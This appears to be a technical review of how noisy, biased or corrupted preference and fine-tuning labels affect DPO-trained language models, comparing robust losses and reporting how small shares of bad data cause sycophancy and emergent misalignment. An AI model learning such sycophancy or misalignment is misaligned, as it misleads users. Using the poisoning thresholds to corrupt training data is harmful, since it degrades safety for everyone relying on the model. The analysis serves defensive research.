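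Suppose the target rule is "prefer the safer response" and a second rule also gives some credit for agreeing with the user. The two rules disagree on 10% of pairs. If annotators follow the target except on those pairs, 10% of the labels are wrong, but every label fits the second rule, so minimising the loss does not favour the target. On the labelled pairs, the result is no worse than the single-pair formula predicts, because all the labels on the disputed pairs are wrong. But the model may also apply the second rule to new prompts, where the two rules may disagree far more often.

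In simulations, Luo and colleagues measured the angle between the learned and true directions. The angle was about 9 degrees with clean labels. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, DPO's angle was about 22 degrees when the flips were random and 34 degrees when they depended on a feature. Random errors therefore cancel only partly when data is limited. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an earlier study of models trained on a weaker model's labels, likewise concluded that the structure of the mistakes matters as well as their number.

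Errors can also be correlated between annotators, which makes their chance errors cancel less well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 under shared conditions, a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group makes them worth only about 48 independent annotators. The correlation doesn't change the average bias, though. A consistent bias remains even if every annotator works alone, and hiring more of them only gives a more precise measure of it.

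Sycophancy is a realistic case of a second rule. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider annotators who tend to favour whichever response agrees with the user. These annotators' labels can teach a model to agree with every user, even if the dataset has equal numbers of users on each side of a dispute, because the rule depends on how the response relates to the prompt.

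The share of labels favoring agreement doesn't determine whether agreement or correction gets the higher average reward. When one set of rewards can explain the labels, agreement gets the higher average if the average log-odds of an agreeing response beating a correcting one are positive. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, against an excellent correction. Agreement wins 54% of all labels, but correction has the higher average reward because the one strong preference outweighs the nine mild ones, making the average log-odds −0.09.

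Shapira and colleagues also measured this tilt in public reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a first reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. Because correction scored higher on most prompts, a developer who looked only at the average across all prompts would miss the large group where agreement scored higher.

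### What the thresholds assume

The formula for one pair assumes unlimited labels, training that continues to the minimum of the loss, and a model that can give each response any reward. The Borda result also assumes that developers compare all pairs equally often, although its more general form instead weights each opponent by how often it appears. The A, B, C example also assumes that annotators always follow their rankings.

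Real training breaks all of these assumptions. Most pairs have a single label, so the learned preference depends heavily on similar pairs. Developers usually stop before the loss reaches its minimum, which may leave hard pairs barely learned in either direction. A limited model can make errors even on clean data, and a different loss can give the same wrong label more or less weight. The thresholds are therefore more useful for explaining why tolerance varies than for predicting the share at which a particular model will fail.

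A reversed reward also doesn't always reverse behaviour. At 40% engagement labels, the reward model in the example scores B 0.31 higher than A. If the reference model is 99 times as likely to give A as B, training with β at 0.5 lowers those odds to about 54 to 1, and with β at 0.1 to about 5 to 1. The model still refuses much more often than it gives the friendly answer, though training has moved it in the wrong direction. A safety test that records only the most likely response would show no change.

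### Replies to the problem of hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed having the reward model predict a range of rewards for each response instead of a single score. If annotators applied different objectives, a response that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range. Developers can then judge each response cautiously, by the low end of its range. On the mixed HH-RLHF data, the best version of this method lowered the rate of reversed preferences on jailbreaks from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without the cautious scoring, the same model did worse than standard training, at 32.1%. The improvement therefore came from the cautious scoring, and 13.4% was still well above the 3.7% from harmlessness labels alone.

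Later work tries to separate the objectives. *MiCRo* (2025) fits several Bradley–Terry models at once and weights each one according to the prompt. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) that two-way comparisons are not enough for this and that developers need preferences over three responses. Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which labels came from the same person is enough for an approximate correction to DPO. If every type of annotator labels every pair, training only on unanimous pairs recovers the average reward across types, but it discards all the disagreements. In a test with three simulated types, this method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

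These methods are designed to find a fair compromise between people's preferences. A developer with off-target data doesn't want a compromise, because averaging safety with engagement would still let engagement influence the learned preference. Separating the two would help, but the labels don't identify which component is safety, so the developer needs outside information, such as a record of the instructions each annotator received.

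Developers can also change how they combine labels. Some collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, training then ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the A, B, C example, this keeps A on top until engagement labels reach 50%. Nash learning, which optimises the language model directly against pairwise preferences, would also choose A up to that point. Neither method helps with a single pair whose labels already favour the wrong response. With t = 0.5 and o = −3, the majority switches to the wrong response at the same 21%, and above that share every label kept for that pair is wrong.

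A developer who knows which unwanted rule the labels have taught can penalize that rule directly. For a model that learns to agree with users' false beliefs, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest deduction from the reward that stops training from making such agreement more common. The method requires a detector that can tell agreement from neutrality, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues prove that the deduction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they do not test whether it preserves more of the model's other abilities than a cruder penalty would.

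## What share of off-target pairs have trained models tolerated?

DPO has usually still improved models when researchers randomly flipped 40% of the training labels, though by much less than with the original labels. Researchers scored these models on helpfulness or summary quality, so it is unclear how much safety the models lost. Systematic errors have changed models even when they made up a far smaller share of the training data, but most of that evidence comes from SFT.

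### Random flips

Three recent studies flipped labels at several rates and trained a model with DPO at each rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 20,000 pairs each from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the trained model's response was more helpful than a reference response. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF and TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-5 compared the trained model with the SFT model it started from. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) also used UltraFeedback, but compared the trained model's responses with the dataset's chosen responses.

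The table shows DPO's win rate at each share of added flips.

| Study | Model | Data | Compared with | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | HH-RLHF | Reference response | 84.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| Nishimori and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | UltraFeedback | Reference response | 60.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | SFT model | 85.4% | 80.4% | – | 69.8% |
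| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | SFT model | 75.4% | 68.2% | – | 58.2% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | TL;DR | SFT model | 72.2% | 64.6% | – | 56.1% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | TL;DR | SFT model | 73.9% | 65.4% | – | 54.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | Phi-3-mini | UltraFeedback | Chosen response | 43.8% | – | 36.2% | – |

The two Llama models trained on HH-RLHF start within a point of each other and end almost ten points apart. Several differences between the studies could explain this, including the judge, the portion of the dataset and the responses used for comparison. Nishimori and colleagues also started from the Instruct version of the model, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Neither study tested which of these differences mattered.

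A win rate is easiest to interpret when measured against the SFT model, because 50% then means no improvement from DPO. Measured in points above 50%, Llama's gain on HH-RLHF fell from 35.4 to 19.8 at 40% flips, a loss of 44%. Qwen lost 68% of its gain on the same data. On TL;DR, Llama lost 73% and Qwen 81%. At 20% flips, all four models kept between 64% and 86% of their gains. The results from Nishimori and colleagues look much more reassuring, but their 79.6% at 40% flips may partly reflect what the model could already do before DPO, since their main results include no win rate for the SFT model.

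Kim and colleagues also tried a flip rate of 60%, and the win rate dropped to 27.0%. With most labels flipped, DPO should learn the opposite of the intended preference. The win rate is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, again because there is no SFT model to compare with.

*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) reports that flipping 20% of labels lowered DPO's performance by 8.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following. Three DPO variants that treat individual tokens differently lost 2.9% to 5.4%. If the 8.7% is a fraction of DPO's original win rate of 62.8%, the loss is about 5.5 points, well within the range of the other studies. If it means percentage points, the loss is slightly larger than that of any model in the table at 20%.

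### Different measures of the same damage

The apparent tolerance also depends on what the researchers measure. In a simpler experiment, Nishimori and colleagues trained a small network to prefer the larger of two handwritten digits, using the same logistic loss as DPO. Its accuracy on new pairs fell from 89.8% with no training pairs flipped to 58.3% with 40% flipped. The language models lost about five points at the same flip rate.

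One likely reason is that the digit network went through its 10,000 pairs a hundred times, which gave it many chances to memorise wrong labels, while the language models saw each pair only once during DPO. Accuracy and win rate also measure different things. A model can misjudge many pairs of responses and still write better responses than before, because a general tendency in the right direction is enough.

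In a test on maternal health, Kim and colleagues got opposite results from two measures. They trained Phi-3-mini to turn a health worker's instructions into a scoring rule for deciding which mothers should receive a limited number of phone calls. When they flipped 30% of the preferences, the model's rules scored about 4% higher against rules written by people. But the resulting decisions' win rate, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, fell slightly, from 15.4% to 13.8%.

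Kim and colleagues suggest that the labels were already unreliable, and that extra noise may have stopped the model from fitting accidental patterns in them. Whether or not this is right, a developer could have concluded that flips helped or that they did harm, depending on which of the two measures they used.

### Why an earlier study found a steeper fall

In the 2024 experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler, ten more points of noise above the 40% mark lowered the model's win rate by 20 to 30 points. The model was older and smaller than those in the table, but much of the difference in results probably comes from the experiment's design.

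The older experiments went up to 50% noise, while most of the newer ones stop at 40%. At 50%, the labels are random and contain no information about which response is better, so any gain from DPO must be gone by then. A model that keeps most of its gain up to 40% therefore has to lose it over the last ten percentage points, which partly explains the steep fall at the end.

Their labels were also perfectly clean before they added noise. A single 11-billion-parameter reward model both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so at 0% noise every label agreed with the judge. Real preference data already contains errors, as Wang, Liu and colleagues point out about their own 0% condition. If a share ε₀ of the labels is already wrong and researchers flip a random share f, the total becomes

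ε = ε₀ + f · (1 − 2ε₀).

Flipping a fraction f of the labels raises the noise by less than f, because some flips correct labels that were wrong. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that 25–30% of HH-RLHF's labels are noisy. Starting from 25%, flipping 20% of the labels brings the total noise to 35%, and flipping 40% brings it to 45%, so each ten points of flips adds only five points of noise.

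On this scale, the Llama model that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF lost 5.0 points as total noise rose from 25% to 35%, and another 10.6 as it rose to 45%. This is still less than the loss Gao, Alon and Metzler found, but the gap is much smaller than it appears from the raw flip rates. In both studies, DPO was still somewhat useful at about 45% total noise.

The conversion is approximate because it treats the existing errors as random. Many disagreements over HH-RLHF labels are also about taste or thresholds, so the true starting error rate, ε₀, may be lower. If ε₀ were 15%, flipping 40% of the labels would bring the total to 43%.

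### Why the same share does more damage in some datasets

Im and Li analysed what determines tolerance to random flips. Their theory represents each prompt by its embedding. The prompts form two clusters that call for opposite answers, and preference training has to find the boundary between them. The analysis covers a limited number of training steps, which is closer to how developers train language models than assuming that the loss reaches its minimum.

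If the clusters are tight and far apart, the model's error on new prompts stays near zero until the flip rate approaches one half. With more data, it can get closer to one half before the error rises. If the clusters overlap, the error grows much earlier. In that case, the number of pairs needed to keep the error low grows at least in proportion to

1 / (1 − 2ε)².

A developer would need about 2.8 times as many pairs with 20% of labels flipped as with clean labels, 6.3 times as many at 30%, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%. By this rule, 20,000 pairs with 40% random flips are worth about 800 clean pairs. This may explain some of the tolerance in the table. If a model can learn most of what it would from the full dataset with only a few hundred clean pairs, a dataset of 20,000 can tolerate a lot of random noise.

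The number of randomly flipped pairs is not harmful in itself. Doubling a dataset at a fixed flip rate doubles the wrong labels, but the model learns more accurately because correct labels outnumber wrong ones by a larger amount.

To test the theory, Im and Li trained Llama 3.1 8B on two of Anthropic's evaluation datasets, with flip rates from 0% to 50%. One dataset concerns a "desire to remove safety precautions". The other concerns willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between parties who can't communicate. The model represented the two sides of the safety question less distinctly. Their average embeddings were 5.1 apart, compared with 18.3 for acausal trade. As predicted, accuracy started to decline at a lower flip rate on the safety question than on acausal trade.

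Tolerance depends on the model as well as the data. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B separated the two sides most clearly and tolerated flips best, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama model did worst on both. This fits the higher tolerance that Nishimori and colleagues found in an instruction-tuned model, though they did not compare it with the untuned version.

### What win rates leave out about safety

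Of these experiments, Im and Li's test on safety precautions comes closest to measuring how random flips affect safety, but it measures only whether the model ranks two answers correctly, not how often a trained model complies with harmful requests. Ji and Wan measured safety with the classifier Llama Guard, which rated 76.2% of the DPO model's responses safe. But they reported this score only for training without added flips, so their study doesn't show how flips affect it.

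A win rate for helpfulness can't replace such a score. About a quarter of the comparisons originally collected for HH-RLHF concern harmlessness, and flipping one of these marks the more harmful response as preferred, which is often the one that does what the user asked. A helpfulness judge could give a higher score to a model that had learned to comply, so the win rate might improve as safety declined.

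Averages can also hide a serious failure. Suppose 5% of the test prompts are harmful requests, and the model goes from winning all of those comparisons to losing all of them. If nothing else changes, its overall win rate drops by five percentage points, about the same drop that Nishimori and colleagues measured at 40% flips. There is no evidence that their model failed in this way, but the win rate could not have ruled it out.

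Im and Li's result gives some reason to expect safety to be more fragile than helpfulness. If models generally represent safety distinctions less clearly than other preferences, fewer random label flips will be enough to damage safety. Two datasets are too few to establish that they do, and models may separate a request for an obvious crime from a harmless request much more easily than they separate the statements in Im and Li's test.

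### Consistent errors in supervised fine-tuning

Researchers have varied the share of consistently bad data mainly in experiments on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow bad data can cause. These experiments use SFT, which trains the model to imitate single examples rather than to favour a better response over a worse one, so their thresholds for bad data don't carry over directly to preference pairs.

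OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes mixtures of good and bad examples that always total 6,000. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also used 6,000 examples and varied the share of wrong ones from 10% to 90%. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed code with security flaws and ordinary helpful conversations. All three studies tested GPT-4o on questions unrelated to the bad data.

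| Study (all SFT) | Bad examples | Good examples | Misalignment on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | Appears at 25% bad data |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | Insecure code | Secure code | Mild at 75% bad data |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Obviously wrong financial advice | Correct financial advice | 0% at 50% bad data, 9.5% at 75%, 22.5% at 90% |
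| Ouyang and colleagues | Subtly wrong financial advice | Correct financial advice | 0% at 50% bad data, 5.0% at 75%, 38.9% at 90% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong code | Correct code | 0% at every share up to 90% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | Helpful conversations | Below 0.4% at every share up to 90% |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that safety and performance both drop dramatically when only 10% of the data is wrong, but in their tables, the finance and code models trained on that mixture show no misalignment. Code quality also barely changed, with 3% of answers poor or dangerous compared with 4% for the original GPT-4o. The tables are more credible than the conclusion, but the tests may have missed rare failures. The researchers tested each model at temperature 0, where it gives its most likely answer, so a harmful answer it would otherwise give one time in twenty might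 never appear.

A model can also change internally before it visibly misbehaves. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, from OpenAI, tracked an internal feature that is active in text by morally questionable characters. The feature became substantially more active when 5% of the training data was bad, while the measured rate of misalignment was still 0%. A larger share of bad data produced the misbehaviour. This suggests that the share of bad data at which misbehaviour becomes visible is an upper limit on the share at which the damage begins.

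### The share that matters may be local

Dubiński and colleagues found that the apparent tolerance in their own experiment came largely from the test questions. When they changed the prompts to resemble the insecure-code data, models trained on 20% bad data gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment remained even with 5% bad data. The models looked safe on standard questions because the ordinary conversations in training had taught them to behave well in ordinary contexts.

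Raising the share of bad data from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's rate only from 22.3% to 25.0%. A likely explanation is that every coding example was insecure at both shares. The model could fit the whole dataset by behaving badly in contexts that looked like the code and well in all others, so the good conversations did little to correct it.

In a second experiment, one version of the dataset contained 20% fish recipes with a harmful ingredient and 80% sound recipes for other dishes. After training on this version, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to three standard questions. When the same questions were adapted to be about the sea or fishing, 1.4% to 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Its accuracy on a general test of truthfulness was unchanged, so that test would not have revealed the problem either.

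The same explanation fits some of the differences in the table of SFT results. Health advice resembles the everyday questions that researchers use to test for misalignment, and it produced misbehaviour at a smaller share of the training data than code did. The explanation also fits *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), in which adding unrelated conversations to bad data about finance, medicine or sport reduced misalignment slightly at best. The subject of the bad data mattered far more than dilution. These comparisons involve different models and tests, so they are weaker evidence than Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

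This is another reason to measure ε separately for each type of request in preference data, since a small share of the whole dataset can include every pair about one kind of danger. Random flips are much less likely to cause this problem because they spread errors across all types of request.

Misalignment doesn't always increase with the share of bad data. Dubiński and colleagues found that, on some individual questions, it peaked at an intermediate share and then declined as the share rose further. This happened across repeated training runs, so it was probably not chance. A developer who tests only one mixture therefore can't assume that every smaller share of bad data is safer.

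### Number of bad examples against their share

Most of these experiments fix the total amount of data, so the number of bad examples rises with their share. A few results help separate the effects of the two.

In Paulo and colleagues' experiment on bad career advice, a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples with no good ones mixed in, was enough to produce the full misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a mixture of 300 bad examples and 5,700 good ones produced no measurable misalignment. The models and subjects differ, but the comparison suggests that the result depends on the good examples as well as the number of bad ones.

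The share of bad examples alone doesn't determine a model's misalignment rate. When Rosser and Lee randomly removed half of a dataset that was 50% bad financial advice, the share stayed almost the same, but the number of bad examples halved and misaligned responses fell from 18.7% to 13.9%. Two of the attribution methods they compared left similar shares of bad advice in the data but led to different misalignment rates. Filtering by activation differences left 32% bad advice and a misalignment rate of 6.1%, while filtering by influence functions left 29% and a rate of 12.2%.

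The result therefore depended on which examples remained as well as on their share. This fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that some bad examples have much more influence than others. It also makes any single threshold less useful to a developer, because two datasets with the same ε may contain examples that differ greatly in influence.

Staying below the thresholds in these experiments does not guarantee safety. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* notes research in which much smaller fractions of deliberately corrupted data changed models' behaviour.

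Evidence from preference pairs also suggests that a small share of off-target data can matter when the errors are consistent. In OLMo 2, 8% of the pairs accounted for most of the lost refusals, and Bhalla and colleagues put their goblins in only 5% of the SFT and DPO prompts. Neither experiment gradually increased the share of consistently off-target pairs from zero, so the share at which DPO begins to lose safety remains unknown.

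## Why do some loss functions discount wrong pairs while others learn them?

DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose labels most strongly contradict the model's current preferences. A flipped pair becomes one of these once the model has learned the right preference from the rest of the data. Some alternative losses reduce this weight, and others let the correct pairs cancel the effect of the flipped ones. Both approaches can work well against random flips, but they help much less against off-target pairs that follow a rule. Reducing the weight can also limit what the model learns from correct pairs that are hard to learn.

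### How hard a wrong pair pulls

To keep the formulas short, let g stand for the margin after multiplication by β, so that DPO's loss on a pair is −log σ(g). On each pair, a training step moves the parameters in proportion to

σ(−g) · [∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x)].

The part in brackets is the direction that makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(−g) is the pair's weight, which determines how far the parameters move.

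Every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, whether its label is right or wrong. Suppose the model then learns from similar pairs to favour a refusal over a harmful answer by a margin of 4. A pair that marks the refusal as chosen now has a weight of 0.018, so it has almost no further effect. If the label is flipped, the pair's margin is −4 and its weight is 0.982, which gives it about 55 times as much effect as the correct pair.

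A few wrong labels can therefore hold back many correct ones. If all the clean labels for a comparison agree and a share ε of them flip, the opposing pulls balance when

(1 − ε) · σ(−g) = ε · σ(g), which gives g = log((1 − ε) / ε).

With 10% flips, the margin stops at 2.2, where each wrong label pulls nine times as hard as each correct one.

Most real pairs are labeled only once, so only what the model has learned from similar pairs can counteract a wrong label. A large model that sees the data several times can still fit that label individually. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute DPO's tendency to overfit noisy labels to the large weights it gives misranked pairs.

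### Corrections based on the flip rate

Conservative DPO treats each label as correct with probability 1 − c. Its loss mixes the two label orders:

loss = −(1 − c) · log σ(g) − c · log σ(−g).

The weight becomes (1 − c) − σ(g), which reaches zero at g = log((1 − c) / c), a margin of 2.2 when c = 0.1. Above that margin the weight is negative, and training pulls the margin back down, which keeps it from growing indefinitely on any one pair. But this does little to discount a pair whose label the model strongly contradicts, since the weight is still 0.88 at g = −4.

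Conservative DPO doesn't recover the clean preference either. Suppose 90% of clean labels favour response a and 30% of all labels then flip, so 66% favour a. The clean labels imply a margin of 2.2. DPO learns a margin of 0.66 from the noisy labels, and conservative DPO with c = 0.3 learns only 0.26, because it softens labels that the flips have already softened.

A more flexible version sets c separately for each pair. *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) estimates the confidence in each label with a small reward model that reads the language model's internal activations. On three safety benchmarks, an average of 21.4% of responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way were toxic, compared with 25.7% after ordinary DPO. The method also builds new training pairs from the model's own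 responses. Ordinary DPO on pairs built with the same reward model lowered the figure to 22.8%, so the new data probably accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the whole method improved on ordinary DPO by only about one point.

Robust DPO, unlike the conservative version, subtracts the flipped loss. With ℓ(g) for −log σ(g), the formula is

loss = [(1 − ε) · ℓ(g) − ε · ℓ(−g)] / (1 − 2ε).

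Take a pair whose correct label gives a margin of g. The dataset contains the correct label with probability 1 − ε and the flipped one, which turns g into −g, with probability ε. The expected loss is therefore

{(1 − ε) · [(1 − ε) · ℓ(g) − ε · ℓ(−g)] + ε · [(1 − ε) · ℓ(−g) − ε · ℓ(g)]} / (1 − 2ε).

The two ℓ(−g) terms cancel. The coefficients of ℓ(g) add up to (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, which cancels the denominator and leaves ℓ(g), the loss on clean data.

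Robust DPO offsets wrong pairs by giving correct pairs more weight, without discounting the wrong ones. With ε = 0.1, a flipped pair at g = −4 has a weight of 1.11, more than in DPO. But correct pairs at g = 4 have a weight of 0.14 instead of 0.02, and there are nine times as many of them. The net pull is 0.9 × 0.143 − 0.1 × 1.107 = 0.018, the same as for a clean pair in DPO.

The cancellation works only if the developer knows ε and every pair is equally likely to flip. If the true rate is 20% and the developer enters 10%, noise equivalent to a 12.5% flip rate remains. If the developer enters too high a rate, the expected loss on pairs whose clean labels are nearly unanimous keeps falling as the margin grows, so the loss no longer limits the model's confidence. Wang, Liu and colleagues warn that a badly chosen rate can make both robust and conservative DPO perform worse than ordinary DPO.

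### Losses that need no exact flip rate

A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals the same constant, K. Let R be a model's average loss on clean labels. If a share ε of the labels flip at random, the average becomes

(1 − ε) · R + ε · (K − R) = (1 − 2ε) · R + ε · K.

If ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) is the same for every margin g, the model with the lowest loss on clean labels also has the lowest expected loss when labels are flipped at random with probability ε, as long as ε is below one half. Training with such a loss doesn't require knowing ε. For DPO's loss, the sum rises from 1.4 at a margin of 0 to 4.0 at a margin of 4, so random flips penalise confident models.

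Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses for preference training. One is the sigmoid loss, σ(−g), whose weight is σ(g) · σ(−g). This is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and about 0.02 at both 4 and −4, so the loss discounts pairs whose labels the model strongly contradicts. Another is the "unhinged" loss, a straight line whose weight is the same at every margin. Correct pairs keep their full weight even after the model has learned them, so they continue to outweigh the wrong pairs, which are fewer. A loss can therefore tolerate random flips without discounting wrong pairs.

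Nishimori and colleagues prove that minimising a symmetric loss ranks responses in the right order, which is enough for the trained model to improve on the reference model. However, the model learns only which response most labels favour, not how large the majority is. If 55% of labels favour response a, DPO settles at a margin of 0.2, while the symmetric sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

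The paper also covers errors that depend on which response should have won. If the first response is better in 80% of pairs, flipping half the labels in the other 20% is equivalent to flipping 10% of all labels at random, when the order of the responses is arbitrary. The paper's motivating example, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's responses to those of an older model, doesn't fit this result well, because all the errors would fall on pairs that the older model should have won, and reordering the responses would not spread them to other pairs. The annotator would also mislabel all of those pairs, while the proof requires error rates below one half.

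Dr. DPO, short for distributionally robust DPO, uses the loss

loss = −β′ · log mean[σ(g)^(1/β′)].

Dr. DPO multiplies DPO's weight on each pair by σ(g)^(1/β′), divided by the average of that quantity over the data, so a pair counts less when the model gives its label a lower probability. With β′ = 1 and the average taken over the whole dataset, minimising this loss maximises the mean of σ(g), which is equivalent to minimising the sigmoid loss. At that setting, Dr. DPO therefore tolerates random label flips as well as a symmetric loss does. In practice, developers average over small batches, so the match is only approximate.

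*ROPO* (2024) alternates between training with a loss that reduces the gradients of uncertain pairs and removing the pairs with the highest losses. This filtering can also discard useful prompts, so the method uses rejection sampling, which generates new responses and keeps only some of them, to recover part of what was discarded.

Wang, Liu and colleagues derive a further loss, unbiased DPO (UDPO), by working out how flips distort the model that DPO learns and then reversing the distortion:

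loss = −log[(e^g + a) / (e^g + 1)], where a = c / (1 − c).

Here c is the assumed flip rate. For c = 0.1, the weight peaks at 0.5 when g is about −1.1, then falls toward zero as the contradiction grows, reaching 0.12 at g = −4. The developer needs only an upper bound on the flip rate, which is much easier to supply than the exact rate that robust DPO requires.

That guarantee assumes that clean labels always agree. With c set to 40%, the loss treats any comparison with at least 60% agreement as if its clean labels were unanimous. If 70% of careful annotators would favour a partial answer and 30% a refusal, training would keep strengthening the preference for the partial answer without limit. A high upper bound can therefore erase real disagreement about borderline requests.

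### Influence functions and the redescending property

Robust statistics provides a common test for these losses. Let θ*(ε) be the parameters that minimise a loss when a share ε of the pairs have flipped labels. The influence function, which attribution methods apply to single examples, is here the size of the derivative of θ*(ε) at ε = 0, so a small share ε moves the parameters by about ε times this value. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, apply this to DPO and several of its variants. For DPO, the derivative is

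−H⁻¹ · (average gradient of the loss on flipped pairs),

where H is again the Hessian, here computed on clean data. The weight that a loss gives to contradicted pairs therefore determines how much they can move the model.

A single extreme number can move the mean of a set of numbers any distance. It can move the median only a little, but it keeps that influence however extreme it is. A redescending estimator of the centre gives the number less influence as it gets more extreme, until it has practically none. For preference pairs, a loss is redescending if a flipped pair's influence falls to zero as g goes to minus infinity.

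DPO is like the median, because its weight levels off at 1. Conservative DPO levels off at 1 − c and robust DPO at (1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε). In IPO, a variant that uses a squared loss to pull every margin towards a fixed target, the weight grows without limit, as it does for the mean. (Fujisawa and colleagues print conservative DPO with a minus sign between its two terms, but the limit is the same with the correct plus sign.)

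They also conclude that Dr. DPO is not redescending, but this is doubtful. Their proof divides each flipped pair's weight by the average over flipped pairs alone. The flipped pairs all lose weight together, so after the division their average weight stays at 1. The actual loss divides by the average over all pairs, most of which are clean, so the weight of an extreme flipped pair does go to zero.

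DPO minimises the KL divergence between the data and the model's predictions. KL divergence is very sensitive to data that the model gives almost no probability. Fujisawa and colleagues' own method, Hölder-DPO, replaces it with the Hölder divergence, which multiplies DPO's weight by σ(g)^γ. Setting γ to zero gives DPO. With γ = 2, the weight at g = −4 falls from 0.98 to about 0.0003.

The table compares the weights at three margins. Conservative DPO, robust DPO and unbiased DPO assume a flip rate of 10%.

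| Loss | g = −4 | g = 0 | g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.88 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| Robust DPO | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Unbiased DPO | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.0003 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

In practice, Fujisawa and colleagues train with a slightly different loss, because they replace an integral that is too hard to compute with an average over the training pairs. With p = σ(g) and their default of γ = 2, the loss on a pair is −3p² + 2p³. Flipping the label turns p into 1 − p, and the losses for the two labels always add up to −1. At this setting, Hölder-DPO is therefore symmetric as well as redescending. Symmetry alone would make it tolerate random flips, even if the flipped pairs did not lie at extreme margins.

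A loss's weight on strongly contradicted pairs poorly predicts how well it works. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' flip experiments, the Llama model's average win rate was 71% for DPO and conservative DPO, 82% for IPO, and 85–86% for robust DPO, Dr. DPO and unbiased DPO. IPO should be the most vulnerable by the influence test, but its target margin is modest, so the model may rarely contradict a pair strongly enough for the large weights to matter. There were also large gaps without added flips, such as 72% for DPO and 87% for IPO on the summarisation data. Part of the benefit may therefore come from limiting how confident the model becomes rather than from tolerating wrong labels.

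### Estimating ε from the trained model

If a loss nearly ignores wrong pairs, the trained model should give their labels a low probability, and a developer can use this to estimate the contamination ratio. Fujisawa and colleagues add a scaling factor ξ to the model's predictions to represent the clean share of the data. With p as the probability that the model gives to each label, their estimate is

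ξ = mean(p) · sum(p^γ) / sum(p^(1+γ)), and ε is estimated as max(0, 1 − ξ).

(The paper prints "min" instead of "max", but "min" would never give a positive estimate.) If 250 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the model assigns a probability of 0 to those and 1 to the rest, then mean(p) is 0.75, the two sums are equal, and the estimate is 25%. The developer then removes the 250 pairs with the lowest probabilities. The method needs no clean validation data or second judge.

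The estimate assumes tail contamination, which means that flipped labels are very unlikely under the true preferences. Close comparisons violate this assumption because either response can plausibly win. Toss-ups also look like contamination, because the formula measures how unevenly the model's confidence is spread, and wrong labels are only one cause of that. Suppose a dataset has no errors, but the model gives half the labels a probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.5 because annotators are evenly split on them. With γ = 2, the estimate is 15%. If the model gives every label the same probability, the estimate is zero however many labels are wrong.

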